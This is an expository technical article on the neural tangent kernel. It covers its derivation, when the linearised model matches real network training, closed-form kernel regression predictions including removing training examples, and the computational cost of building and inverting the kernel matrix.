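# The neural tangent kernel as an approximation to neural-network training, and why it is costly to scale

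## What is the neural tangent kernel, and when does it describe training?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) takes two inputs to a neural network and measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) to study networks with very wide layers, and proved that in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant during training. With a constant kernel and a squared-error loss, training becomes a linear problem with a closed-form solution. Researchers have since used the kernel far from that limit, as an approximation for ordinary networks, to predict what a network will learn from a dataset or how its output would change if some training examples were missing.

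The formula needs a matrix with a row for each output on each training example, and solving equations with that matrix takes far more computation as datasets grow. Even an exact solution describes a simplified model that may not behave like the real network, and more computing power does not reduce that error.

### From a gradient step to a kernel

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) of an input x, such as an image, and a list θ of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, P, is in the trillions for the largest current models. The network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function called the activation. Common activations are tanh and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width of a layer is the number of units in it.

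Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them until the outputs on N examples are close to their targets. A loss function measures the remaining mismatch. The simplest is the squared loss, ½(f(x, θ) − y)² for an example x with target y, summed over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss is the list of its P partial derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step therefore computes the gradient at the current parameters and subtracts η times that gradient from them, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

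The network's output also has a gradient, ∇f(x), which measures how sensitive the output on x is to each parameter. The Jacobian is a table that stacks these gradients as rows, one for each example and each of the network's O outputs, so it has N × O rows and P columns. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the parameters gives, to first order, the resulting change in all the outputs. The only other operation the derivation uses is the inner product of two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the lists point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles.

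Take a network with a single output and train it for one step on the example (x′, y′). By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss is the residual f(x′) − y′ multiplied by the gradient of the output, so the parameters change by

Δθ = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′).

That change in the parameters alters the output on any other input x by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ.

Substituting one expression into the other gives the effect of the training example on x:

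Δf(x) ≈ −η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) gives the same derivation in three lines, and the derivation does not depend on the network's architecture or width. The formula splits the effect of a training step into the learning rate, the current error on the training example, and the kernel. To first order, training on x′ leaves the output on x unchanged if K(x, x′) is zero, and if K(x, x′) is negative, a step that raises the output on x′ lowers the output on x.

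For a network with O outputs, each pair of inputs has an O × O block of kernel values, because a training step that corrects one output can also change another. For a training set of N inputs, these blocks form the kernel matrix, which has N × O rows and N × O columns and equals the Jacobian multiplied by its transpose.

The approximation sign is there because the output curves as the parameters move, an error that shrinks with the square of the step. It disappears in gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Summed over the training examples, the rule becomes a differential equation:

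df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (fₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The equation is exact for a differentiable network of any width, as long as we recompute Kₜ from the current parameters at every moment. (For a different loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the residual.) The exact form saves no work, because getting the current parameters requires training the network. The approximation is to compute the kernel once, at the start, and use K₀ in place of Kₜ from then on.

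### The linearised model

Freezing the kernel amounts to replacing the network with a simpler model, its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around the starting point θ₀:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The linearised model's gradient with respect to θ is ∇f(x, θ₀) at every θ, so its kernel remains ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀) throughout training. The model is linear in its parameters, but it can be as nonlinear in its input as the original network. Its training equation has constant coefficients, which gives a closed-form prediction for the squared loss.

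The linearisation's accuracy depends on how far the parameters move. Sutherland (2023), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, proves a bound for a network with one hidden layer of n units, a smooth activation and fixed output weights. For inputs of bounded size, the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most a constant times D²/√n, where D is the distance the parameters have moved. The proof does not work for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Sutherland quotes a bound for ReLU that shrinks only as the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes 64 times as many units, compared with four times as many for a smooth activation.

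### A two-parameter example

The network f(x) = a·tanh(wx) has one hidden unit and two parameters, a and w. Its derivative with respect to a is tanh(wx), and with respect to w it is a·x·(1 − tanh²(wx)). The kernel is the sum of two products:

K(x, x′) = tanh(wx)·tanh(wx′) + a²·x·x′·(1 − tanh²(wx))·(1 − tanh²(wx′)).

At the starting point a = w = 1, the gradient is (0.762, 0.420) at input 1 and (0.964, 0.141) at input 2, which gives K(1, 1) = 0.756, K(1, 2) = 0.794 and K(2, 2) = 0.949. A step on input 1 therefore changes the output at input 2 slightly more than the output at input 1.

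We now take one training step on input 1, with target 1 and a learning rate of 1, which is large enough to make the errors visible. The output is 0.762, so the residual is −0.238. Under the kernel approximation, the outputs should rise by 0.238 × 0.756 = 0.180 at input 1 and by 0.238 × 0.794 = 0.189 at input 2. The actual step changes the parameters to a = 1.182 and w = 1.100, and the outputs rise by 0.184 and 0.189. The approximation is therefore quite accurate for one step. But the step also raises K(1, 1) from 0.756 to 0.821, so using the old value would underestimate the next step's effect at input 1 by about 8%. Such errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

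The linearised version of this network is a·tanh(x) + (w − 1)·x·(1 − tanh²(x)). It is linear in a and w but not in x, and its kernel stays at its starting values of 0.756, 0.794 and 0.949 throughout training.

### What happens as the width grows

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, writes a wide network with one hidden layer as the sum of n such units divided by √n, with output weights that start at +1 or −1. Each unit contributes the expression above to the kernel, with a² = 1 and the inner product of the two input vectors in place of x·x′. Each of the two gradients in the kernel carries a factor of 1/√n, so the network's kernel is the average of its units' kernels. The starting weights are random and independent, so by the law of large numbers this average approaches a fixed value as n grows. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore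 start with almost the same kernel.

Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. They draw each parameter independently from a standard Gaussian and divide the sum entering each unit by the square root of the previous layer's width. As the hidden layers' widths go to infinity, the kernel at the start of training converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial parameters. In this limit, every output has the same kernel, and the kernel value between two different outputs is zero.

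Their other theorem is that the kernel stays at its limit during training up to some time T, if the activation is twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative and the total size of the training signal stays bounded up to T, as it does for the squared loss. The proof keeps the training set fixed and takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time, which gives a weaker result than letting them all grow together. The kernel stays at its limit because individual activations change less and less as the layers widen. There are so many activations that the output still changes by a finite amount.

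In a small experiment, Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of a four-layer ReLU network at widths of 500 and 10,000, using ten random initializations for each width. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied much more between initializations in the narrower network. After 200 training steps, the narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider network's kernel had hardly changed.

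A limit theorem does not establish how wide a network must be for the approximation to hold. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, showed how fast the error shrinks as all the hidden layers grow together at a common width n. Their theorem covers both gradient descent and gradient flow on the squared loss. It requires distinct training inputs, an activation whose slope does not change abruptly, and an infinite-width kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is above zero, so that any combination of training outputs can be reached by changing the parameters. The learning rate must also stay below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of that matrix. Under these conditions, the gap between the network's output and that of its linearised model is of order 1/√n throughout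 training, and the change in the kernel obeys the same bound.

Their experimental results were mostly better than the bound. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits, the kernel's relative change fell at nearly 1/n. A ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained to separate two classes in 256 small photographs, closely matched its linearised model in outputs, loss and even individual weights. Neither network satisfies the theorem's smoothness condition, so the agreement extends somewhat beyond the proof. Lee and colleagues also trained a wide residual network, a standard image-recognition design, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They again found strong agreement, although here they trained the linearised model by gradient descent instead of solving for its answer.

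The same experiments show where the match weakens. The final error between the network and its linearisation fell as the width grew, but rose with the size of the dataset, which Lee and colleagues varied from 32 to 4,096 examples. A width that suffices for a few hundred images may be too small for many thousands. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, some outputs keep growing for as long as training continues, and if the network and its linearisation differed early in training, the gap became much larger later.

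### Two kernels with one name

The term "NTK" refers to two different objects. The infinite-width NTK depends only on the architecture, so it can be computed without training or even initialising a network. Sutherland derives it for a single hidden layer of ReLU units in which only the first layer's weights are trained. For two inputs at an angle φ to each other, the kernel is their inner product multiplied by (π − φ)/2π. Two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees therefore have a kernel value of 1/6, whatever the random weights. Similar limits exist for deep architectures with convolutions, pooling and attention, given suitable scaling, though computing them exactly can take a lot of compute.

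The empirical NTK is the kernel of one actual network at particular parameter values, as in the two-parameter example. It depends on the random initialization, and one can compute it before, during or after training, including for a network that someone else trained. Lee and colleagues found that the empirical kernel at the start of training predicted the behaviour of finite networks better than the infinite-width kernel did. They explain that the starting kernel of a network of width n differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n because of the random initialization, whereas training changes it by only about 1/n. At width 10,000, ignoring constants, these differences are 1/100 and 1/10,000.

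### How wide is wide enough?

The proofs and the experiments differ greatly on how wide a network must be. Zhu wrote the convergence proof for networks with one hidden layer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and calculated the widths the theorem requires. With tanh units and only 16 training inputs of 8 numbers each, it requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units. With 32 inputs of 16 numbers each, it requires more than 10¹⁶.

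The proof needs almost all of this width to deal with a circular dependency. The kernel stays near its starting value only if the parameters move little, which happens only if the error shrinks quickly, and that requires the kernel to stay near its starting value. The proof assumes that some unit eventually moves too far, then derives a contradiction by showing that no unit could have moved that far by then. Each estimate assumes the worst case. The resulting width is sufficient, but Lee and colleagues' results at 2,048 units suggest that it is far more than necessary. The theorems therefore explain why a linear regime exists, but only measurement can show whether a practical network is in it.

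A network can reach zero training error without being close to linear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that under gradient flow, the squared loss falls exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the changing kernel matrix stays above some positive constant, and the kernel can change a good deal while this condition holds. Successful training is therefore weak evidence for the frozen-kernel approximation, which requires the kernel to stay nearly the same.

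Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to the regime in which the parameters move so little that the linearised model stays accurate. They also showed that large width is not the only way to produce it. If any smooth model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, a tiny movement of the parameters is enough to fit the targets. Over a fixed training time, the gap between the model and its linearisation then shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Width has the same effect in the theorems above because they divide the sum of the units by √n. Dividing by n instead leads a wide network to a different, nonlinear limit that allows feature learning, meaning change in what the internal units respond to.

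## How does the kernel predict what a network learns from a dataset?

For a fixed kernel and a squared loss, a closed-form solution gives the linearised model's output on any input at any point in training. The solution uses the kernel values, the labels and the network's initial outputs, and requires no training run.

### Solving the training equation

Take a network with one output. Write its outputs on the N training inputs at time t as a vector fₜ, its outputs at the start as f₀, and the labels as y. (With O outputs these vectors have N × O entries, and the algebra is the same.) K is the kernel matrix at the start of training. The training equation for these outputs is

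d(fₜ − y)/dt = −ηK(fₜ − y).

The residuals shrink at a rate proportional to their size. With a single training example, K is a number, and the residual at time t is its starting value times e^(−ηKt). With many examples, K is a matrix, and the same solution holds if e^(−ηKt) stands for the matrix exponential, which is defined by putting a matrix into the power series for the ordinary exponential.

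For a new input x, let k(x) be the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. The output on x changes at the rate −η k(x)ᵀ(fₜ − y), where k(x)ᵀ means taking the inner product of k(x) with what follows. Inserting the solution for the residuals and adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))(y − f₀),

where I is the identity matrix. Lee and colleagues derive this formula along with a matching one for the parameters. For gradient descent with finite steps, (I − ηK)ᵗ replaces the exponential. If every eigenvalue of K is positive, the exponential dies away as training continues, and the prediction settles at

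f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

The inverse of the kernel matrix comes from summing the residuals over training. With one example, the sum is the initial residual divided by ηK, where η is the learning rate and K is the example's kernel value with itself. When K is larger, the network fits the example's label faster, so the example changes other outputs for less time.

The same formula can be derived without calculus. Each training step adds a multiple of each kernel value K(x, xᵢ) to the output on x, so the final output is f₀(x) plus a weighted sum of those values, with one weight αᵢ per training example. The final outputs on the training inputs must equal their labels, which gives N equations in N unknowns, Kα = y − f₀. The solution is α = K⁻¹(y − f₀). Statisticians call this method kernel regression and used it long before it was applied to neural networks.

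The inverse K⁻¹ does not always exist. Jacot and colleagues proved that it exists for the infinite-width kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer, if the activation is not a polynomial and the training inputs are distinct points on a sphere. The empirical kernel matrix is the Jacobian times its transpose, so its rank cannot exceed the number of parameters P. If N × O is larger than P, the matrix has no inverse and the linearised model cannot fit every set of labels. A pseudo-inverse then replaces K⁻¹.

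The prediction also depends on the network's random initialization. Jacot and colleagues separate it into k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, which contains the labels, and f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀, which does not. The second part is zero on the training inputs. On other inputs it varies from one initialization to the next, and for infinitely wide networks it averages to zero. Lee and colleagues checked this by training 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the formula throughout training.

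### A dataset of two examples

Suppose there are two training examples, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. A test input has kernel values of 0.95 with the first example and 0.85 with the second, and all outputs start at zero:

K = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], k(x) = (0.95, 0.85), f₀ = 0.

The inverse of K has 5.263 on the diagonal and −4.737 off it. Multiplying k(x)ᵀ by this inverse gives (0.974, −0.026), so the prediction is 0.974y₁ − 0.026y₂. With labels (1, 1) the prediction is 0.947, and with labels (1, −1) it is 1.0.

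The second example has almost no weight, although its kernel value with the test input is 0.85, because it adds almost nothing to the first example, which is closer to the test input. The negative off-diagonal entries of K⁻¹ subtract the overlap between the two. Ranking training examples by their raw kernel values would treat them as almost equally important.

### Patterns of labels and their learning speeds

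An eigenvector of K is a vector that K only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector has one entry per training example, so we can treat it as a pattern of labels. In the two-example dataset, the pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the pattern (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Any pair of labels is a weighted sum of these two patterns.

The model learns each pattern independently. The part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ decays as e^(−ημt), so the model learns the shared pattern 19 times faster than the difference. It fits 95% of the shared pattern by ηt = 1.6 and 95% of the difference by ηt = 30. A step on the first example raises the output on the second by 0.9 times as much. This helps when both labels are 1, but when the labels are opposite, a step on one example reverses most of the effect of a step on the other.

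The condition number of the matrix is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, here 19. In gradient descent with finite steps, the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. Above 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05, the error in the shared pattern grows. At that limit, each step removes only about a tenth of the error in the difference. A high condition number therefore makes training slow, and it causes similar problems for numerical methods that solve for α directly.

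Jacot and colleagues measured these speeds on 512 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They approximated the infinite-width kernel with a network of width 10,000. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the images, so a wide network should learn the average label about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They also trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting outputs only along the second eigenvector. The wider networks stayed closer to the straight path that the theory predicts. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, which Jacot and colleagues attribute to the narrower networks' kernels growing during training.

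Patterns that the network learns slowly also require larger changes in the parameters. When N × O is at most P and the Jacobian has full rank, many parameter settings fit the labels exactly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that gradient descent on the linearised model reaches the setting closest to the starting parameters. The squared distance between the two is (y − f₀)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), which is 1.05 for labels (1, 1) and 20 for labels (1, −1). Sutherland's bound on the linearisation error grows with this squared distance, so it is 19 times weaker for the opposite labels. Labels that don't match the kernel's similarities are therefore slower to learn and more likely to take a real network outside the range where the formula is accurate.

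### Early stopping and the ridge term

Jacot and colleagues use the learning speeds to explain why stopping training early can help. Early stopping leaves the patterns with small eigenvalues mostly unlearned, and these are often the noisier ones. In the example, stopping at ηt = 1 gives a prediction of 0.81 for labels (1, 1), fairly close to the final 0.947. For labels (1, −1), it gives 0.095, far from the final 1.0. Stopping early therefore helps if the second label is a mistake, but hurts if the two examples really do differ.

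A ridge term has a similar effect without stopping the training. It comes from adding a penalty to the loss, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which charges for distance from the starting parameters. Minimising the new loss replaces K⁻¹ with (K + λI)⁻¹:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − f₀).

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls the solution with λ = 0 "ridgeless". With a ridge term, the model fits a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of each pattern, while early stopping fits 1 − e^(−ημt). With λ = 0.1, the model fits 95% of the shared pattern and half of the difference, so the predictions become 0.90 and 0.50. Early stopping separates the two patterns more sharply, because by the time it has fitted half of the difference, it has fitted practically all of the shared pattern.

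The ridge term can also represent noise in the labels. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) shows that penalising the parameters' distance from their initial values corresponds to assuming observation noise in a Gaussian process whose prior covariance is the NTK. It also proves that sufficiently wide networks trained with this penalty stay close to their linearisation.

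Without a ridge term, eigenvalues near zero can ruin predictions, because the formula divides by them. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) show this in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*. They trained only the last layer of a network, leaving the other layers at their random starting values, on 5,000 MNIST digits in two classes, and varied the network's width. The test error rose to a sharp peak at a width of about 5,000, where the kernel matrix first becomes invertible, and fell again for wider networks.

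Larger datasets can make the problem worse because the smallest eigenvalue can fall towards zero as training inputs crowd together. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) study infinitely wide ReLU networks whose depth also increases. If such a network trains to completion, its predictions can become unstable or lose their dependence on the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the predictions remain well behaved if the depth and the stopping time increase at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

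### Removing a training example

The closed form also gives the prediction the model would have made without a given example. In the two-example dataset, removing the second example leaves one equation with K = 1, and the prediction is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Removing it therefore changes the prediction from 0.947 to 0.950 if the labels are (1, 1), and from 1.0 to 0.95 if they are (1, −1).

Removing the second example, which is labelled −1, lowers the prediction. Similarity alone would suggest the opposite, because the test input has a kernel value of 0.85 with that example. To fit opposite labels on two similar inputs, the model learns a function that rises steeply from the second example towards the first, and this slope raises the prediction at the test input.

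For larger datasets it would be wasteful to solve the equations again for every example. With G = (K + λI)⁻¹ and α = Gy, for a model whose outputs start at zero, removing example i changes the prediction on x by exactly

−(k(x)ᵀG)ᵢ αᵢ / Gᵢᵢ.

Removing example i is equivalent to changing its label to the value that a model trained without it would predict. That model already fits the new label perfectly, so including the example has no effect and its weight αᵢ is zero. Lowering label i by one unit lowers αᵢ by Gᵢᵢ, so the label must fall by αᵢ/Gᵢᵢ to bring αᵢ to zero. The prediction on x changes by (k(x)ᵀG)ᵢ for each unit change in the label, which gives the formula.

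In the example with λ = 0, (k(x)ᵀG)₂ is −0.0263 and G₂₂ is 5.263. With labels (1, 1), α₂ is 0.526 and the change is 0.0263 × 0.526/5.263 = 0.003. With labels (1, −1), α₂ is −10 and the change is −0.05. Both changes match the direct calculation.

The answer can depend heavily on the ridge term:

| Labels | Ridge λ | Prediction with both examples | Prediction without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
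| (1, −1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.864 |

Removing the example labelled −1 lowers the prediction by 0.05 without a ridge, but raises it by 0.364 with a ridge of λ = 0.1. The effect changes sign at a λ of only 0.006, so anyone who uses the formula to trace predictions back to training data needs to choose λ carefully, especially when the data contain near-duplicates.

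The quantity αᵢ/Gᵢᵢ is the error that a model trained on all the other examples would make on example i. The average of its square over the dataset estimates the test error without a separate test set. Bachmann and colleagues trace the formula for this error to a 1974 paper by Stone and apply it to the NTK. For the infinite-width kernel of a five-layer network on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the estimate followed the true test error closely from about 500 examples upwards. They also took image classifiers already trained on the large ImageNet collection and retrained only the last layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet18, the formula gave an estimated accuracy of 67.5%, and the measured accuracy was 67.2%. These tests use models that are linear in their trained parameters, so they do not show how well the formula works for a network whose layers are all trained.

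### Classification with the cross-entropy loss

Researchers often apply the squared loss to classification by using numbers such as 1 and −1 as the labels. With the more usual cross-entropy loss, the network's outputs first pass through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum to give a probability for each class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the outputs is softmax(f) − p, where p holds the target probabilities, so the frozen-kernel equation becomes

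dfₜ(x)/dt = −η k(x)ᵀ(softmax(fₜ) − p).

The right-hand side is no longer linear in the outputs, and the equation has no closed-form solution. Lee and colleagues solve it numerically.

A more serious difficulty is that the loss has no minimum at finite parameters, because labels normally give the correct class a probability of 1, which softmax reaches only with infinite outputs. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that the kernel of a fully connected or residual ReLU network of any finite width cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit forever. If it did, its smallest eigenvalue would remain above zero and training would keep increasing the outputs. The parameters would then have to move without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays close to its limit. The result applies to a fixed width and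 unlimited training time, so a very wide network could still stay near its linearisation for a fixed, finite time.

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identify two conditions under which the linearisation does hold for all time. One is a penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on distance from the starting parameters, with any β above zero. The other needs no penalty, but requires every class to have a target probability above zero. Label smoothing, a common technique, does this by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others. For smooth activations and gradient flow, the gap between the network and its linearisation then shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the width n, up to a logarithmic factor. (With label smoothing and the standard softmax, the guarantee covers the probabilities, because adding the same number to all the outputs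 does not change them.)

Both results concern the kernel of the outputs before softmax. The kernel of the probabilities still changes during training. The penalty pulls the parameters towards their starting values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. Plenk and colleagues cite an earlier proof that under weight decay, the outputs of an infinitely wide network end up at zero.

Their experiment suggests the penalty works better in practice than label smoothing. They trained a four-layer network to separate odd from even MNIST digits and tracked the kernel at three inputs. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels and settled with label smoothing, but only after changing a good deal. With the penalty at β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks. The theory is consistent with this, since the width it requires under label smoothing grows very quickly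 as the smallest target probability falls.

With the penalty, a system of nonlinear equations replaces the matrix inverse. Let z be the final outputs on the training inputs. Training stops changing them when

K(softmax(z) − p) + β(z − f₀) = 0.

This has one equation for each unknown, and a numerical solver can find z. The prediction on a new input is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(p − softmax(z))/β.

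The prediction is still a weighted sum of kernel values, and each example's weight is now its remaining error divided by β. Substituting the squared loss into the same two equations gives the ridge formula again, with β as the ridge term.

For the two-example dataset with β = 0.1 and a single output for the log-odds of class A, these equations give the test input a 0.88 probability of class A when both examples belong to class A, and 0.60 when the second belongs to class B. Without the second example, the probability is 0.83. The exact removal formula does not produce 0.83 because it requires predictions to be linear in the labels. One can instead solve the equations again without the example, or approximate the loss near z by a quadratic, which gives an approximate version of the removal formula. Plenk and colleagues use the same quadratic approximation to estimate how much predictions vary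 between random initializations.

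## What does it cost to build, store and invert the kernel matrix?

Using the closed-form prediction instead of training the network requires building the kernel matrix, storing it, and solving a linear system with it. The time or memory required grows at a different rate for each step, so the main obstacle depends on the dataset and the network.

### Counting the operations

Each entry of the kernel matrix is the inner product of two rows of the Jacobian. Each row holds P numbers, so one entry takes P multiplications and about as many additions. The matrix has N²O² entries, but it is symmetric, so we need to compute only about half of them, and the total is about N²O²P operations. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive the same growth rate for this method, which they think most or all earlier work used. Computing the Jacobian takes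 far fewer operations. It requires one backward pass through the network for each of the NO outputs, and each pass takes about as many operations as running the network.

The kernel matrix has N²O² entries. Each takes 8 bytes in double precision, which gives about 16 significant digits, or 4 bytes in single precision, which gives about 7. The Jacobian has NO × P entries, so it is larger than the kernel matrix whenever P exceeds NO. Novak and colleagues avoid storing the whole Jacobian at once by computing each layer's contribution to the kernel in turn and adding it to the total.

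A prediction requires only the solution of Kα = y − f₀, not the inverse of K. The standard direct method, Cholesky factorisation, writes K as a triangular matrix times its transpose, which takes about (NO)³/3 operations. Solving for each new set of labels then takes only about 2(NO)² more operations. The formula for removing a training example also requires the diagonal of the inverse, and computing it for every example roughly doubles the work.

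### Is inversion the bottleneck?

Discussions of kernel methods often treat the cubic term as the main obstacle. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, for example, put the cost of using the full empirical kernel at up to (NO)³ operations. But building the matrix also has a cost, and solving exceeds it only if

(NO)³/3 > (NO)²P, or NO > 3P.

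A network with 25 million parameters would need more than 75 million rows to reach this crossover. The CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 50,000 training images and 10 classes, gives 500,000 rows. Counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation halves both sides, so the rule stays the same. Computing both halves of the symmetric matrix would raise the crossover to 6P rows.

There is a further reason to doubt that inversion is the bottleneck for the empirical kernel. Its matrix has no inverse beyond P rows. If we add a ridge term, we can get exactly the same prediction from a smaller system that has one row per parameter:

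f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f(x) · (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ(y − f₀),

where J is the Jacobian. Building JᵀJ takes about P²NO operations and solving with it takes P³/3. If we always choose the smaller of the two systems, building costs at least three times as much as solving, whatever the size of the dataset.

This comparison assumes that we multiply the Jacobians directly. With faster ways of computing the entries, building the matrix takes less computation, so the solve makes up a larger share of the total. Solve time also grows faster with the number of examples than build time does, so it eventually dominates if we keep the kernel form.

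### Four cases

The table applies these formulas to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and to a small language model. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

| Case | Rows | Entries | Storage, double precision | Operations to build | Operations to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 outputs | 5 × 10⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2 terabytes | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
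| ImageNet, 1 output | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 14 terabytes | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ImageNet, 1,000 outputs | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 14 exabytes | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Language model, 1 million tokens | 10¹¹ | 10²² | 80 zettabytes | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³² |

Published figures agree with the first two rows. Mohamadi and colleagues give the size of the CIFAR-10 matrix as over 1.8 terabytes, which is 2 × 10¹² bytes in binary units. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, give 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and 1.69 × 10¹² entries for just one of the network's 1,000 outputs. Keeping all the outputs multiplies the storage and the number of operations needed to build the matrix by a million, and the number needed to solve the linear system by a billion.

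In the first two cases, building the matrix takes 150 and 58 times as many operations as solving the system. With all 1,000 ImageNet outputs, solving takes 17 times as many operations as building. That matrix has about 50 times as many rows as the network has parameters, so it is better to use the smaller system, which has one row per parameter. Building and solving the smaller system would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/900 of the number needed to solve the large one, but its matrix would still fill 5,000 terabytes.

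The language-model case uses a network with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. At each position in a text, the model outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. A fine-tuning set of a million tokens, about the length of ten novels, therefore gives the kernel matrix 10¹¹ rows. One training pass over this set takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Building the matrix would take more than 10¹⁵ times as many. Keeping only one output per position would reduce the matrix to a million rows, which would take 10²¹ operations to build, but it would discard most of what the full kernel describes.

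Most researchers have therefore worked with small samples or fewer outputs. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues used the full empirical kernel in their 2019 study of wide networks and so never computed it on more than 256 examples.

### A matrix with 500,000 rows

In *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) built and factorised the full empirical kernel matrix of a trained ResNet-50 for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10 outputs. They believe nobody had computed a full empirical NTK for a dataset of this size before.

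One way to handle a kernel matrix too large for memory is to divide it into a grid of blocks, keep it on disk and load at most four blocks at a time. The number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the number of blocks, but smaller blocks need less memory and more data transfer to and from the disk. In tests on matrices of up to 65,536 rows, these transfers took up most of the running time for small matrices but little of it for the largest ones.

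The calculation took 8.8 days and cost an estimated $364. Ameli and colleagues do not say how much of this went on building the matrix, but their prices of $2 an hour for the GPU and $0.20 for the CPU imply about 179 GPU hours and 32 CPU hours. They separately estimate that building this matrix takes 177 GPU hours in single precision, so the GPU time was probably for building and the CPU time for factorising. If so, building took more than five times as long as factorising, even though it ran on much faster hardware.

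At the same speed, one GPU would take about 50 days to build the one-output ImageNet matrix and more than 100,000 years to build the 1,000-output matrix.

### Why the matrix is ill-conditioned

Even with enough computing power, rounding errors can make the solution inaccurate because the kernel matrix's eigenvalues vary widely in size. Label patterns that distinguish between very similar inputs have small eigenvalues, and adding examples introduces ever finer distinctions.

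The eigenvalues of many kernels follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) for some α. The condition number of a matrix with m rows is then about m^α. For α = 2, it is 10⁴ with 100 rows, 10⁸ with 10,000 rows and 2.5 × 10¹¹ with 500,000. Ameli and colleagues report condition numbers above 10¹² for their empirical kernels.

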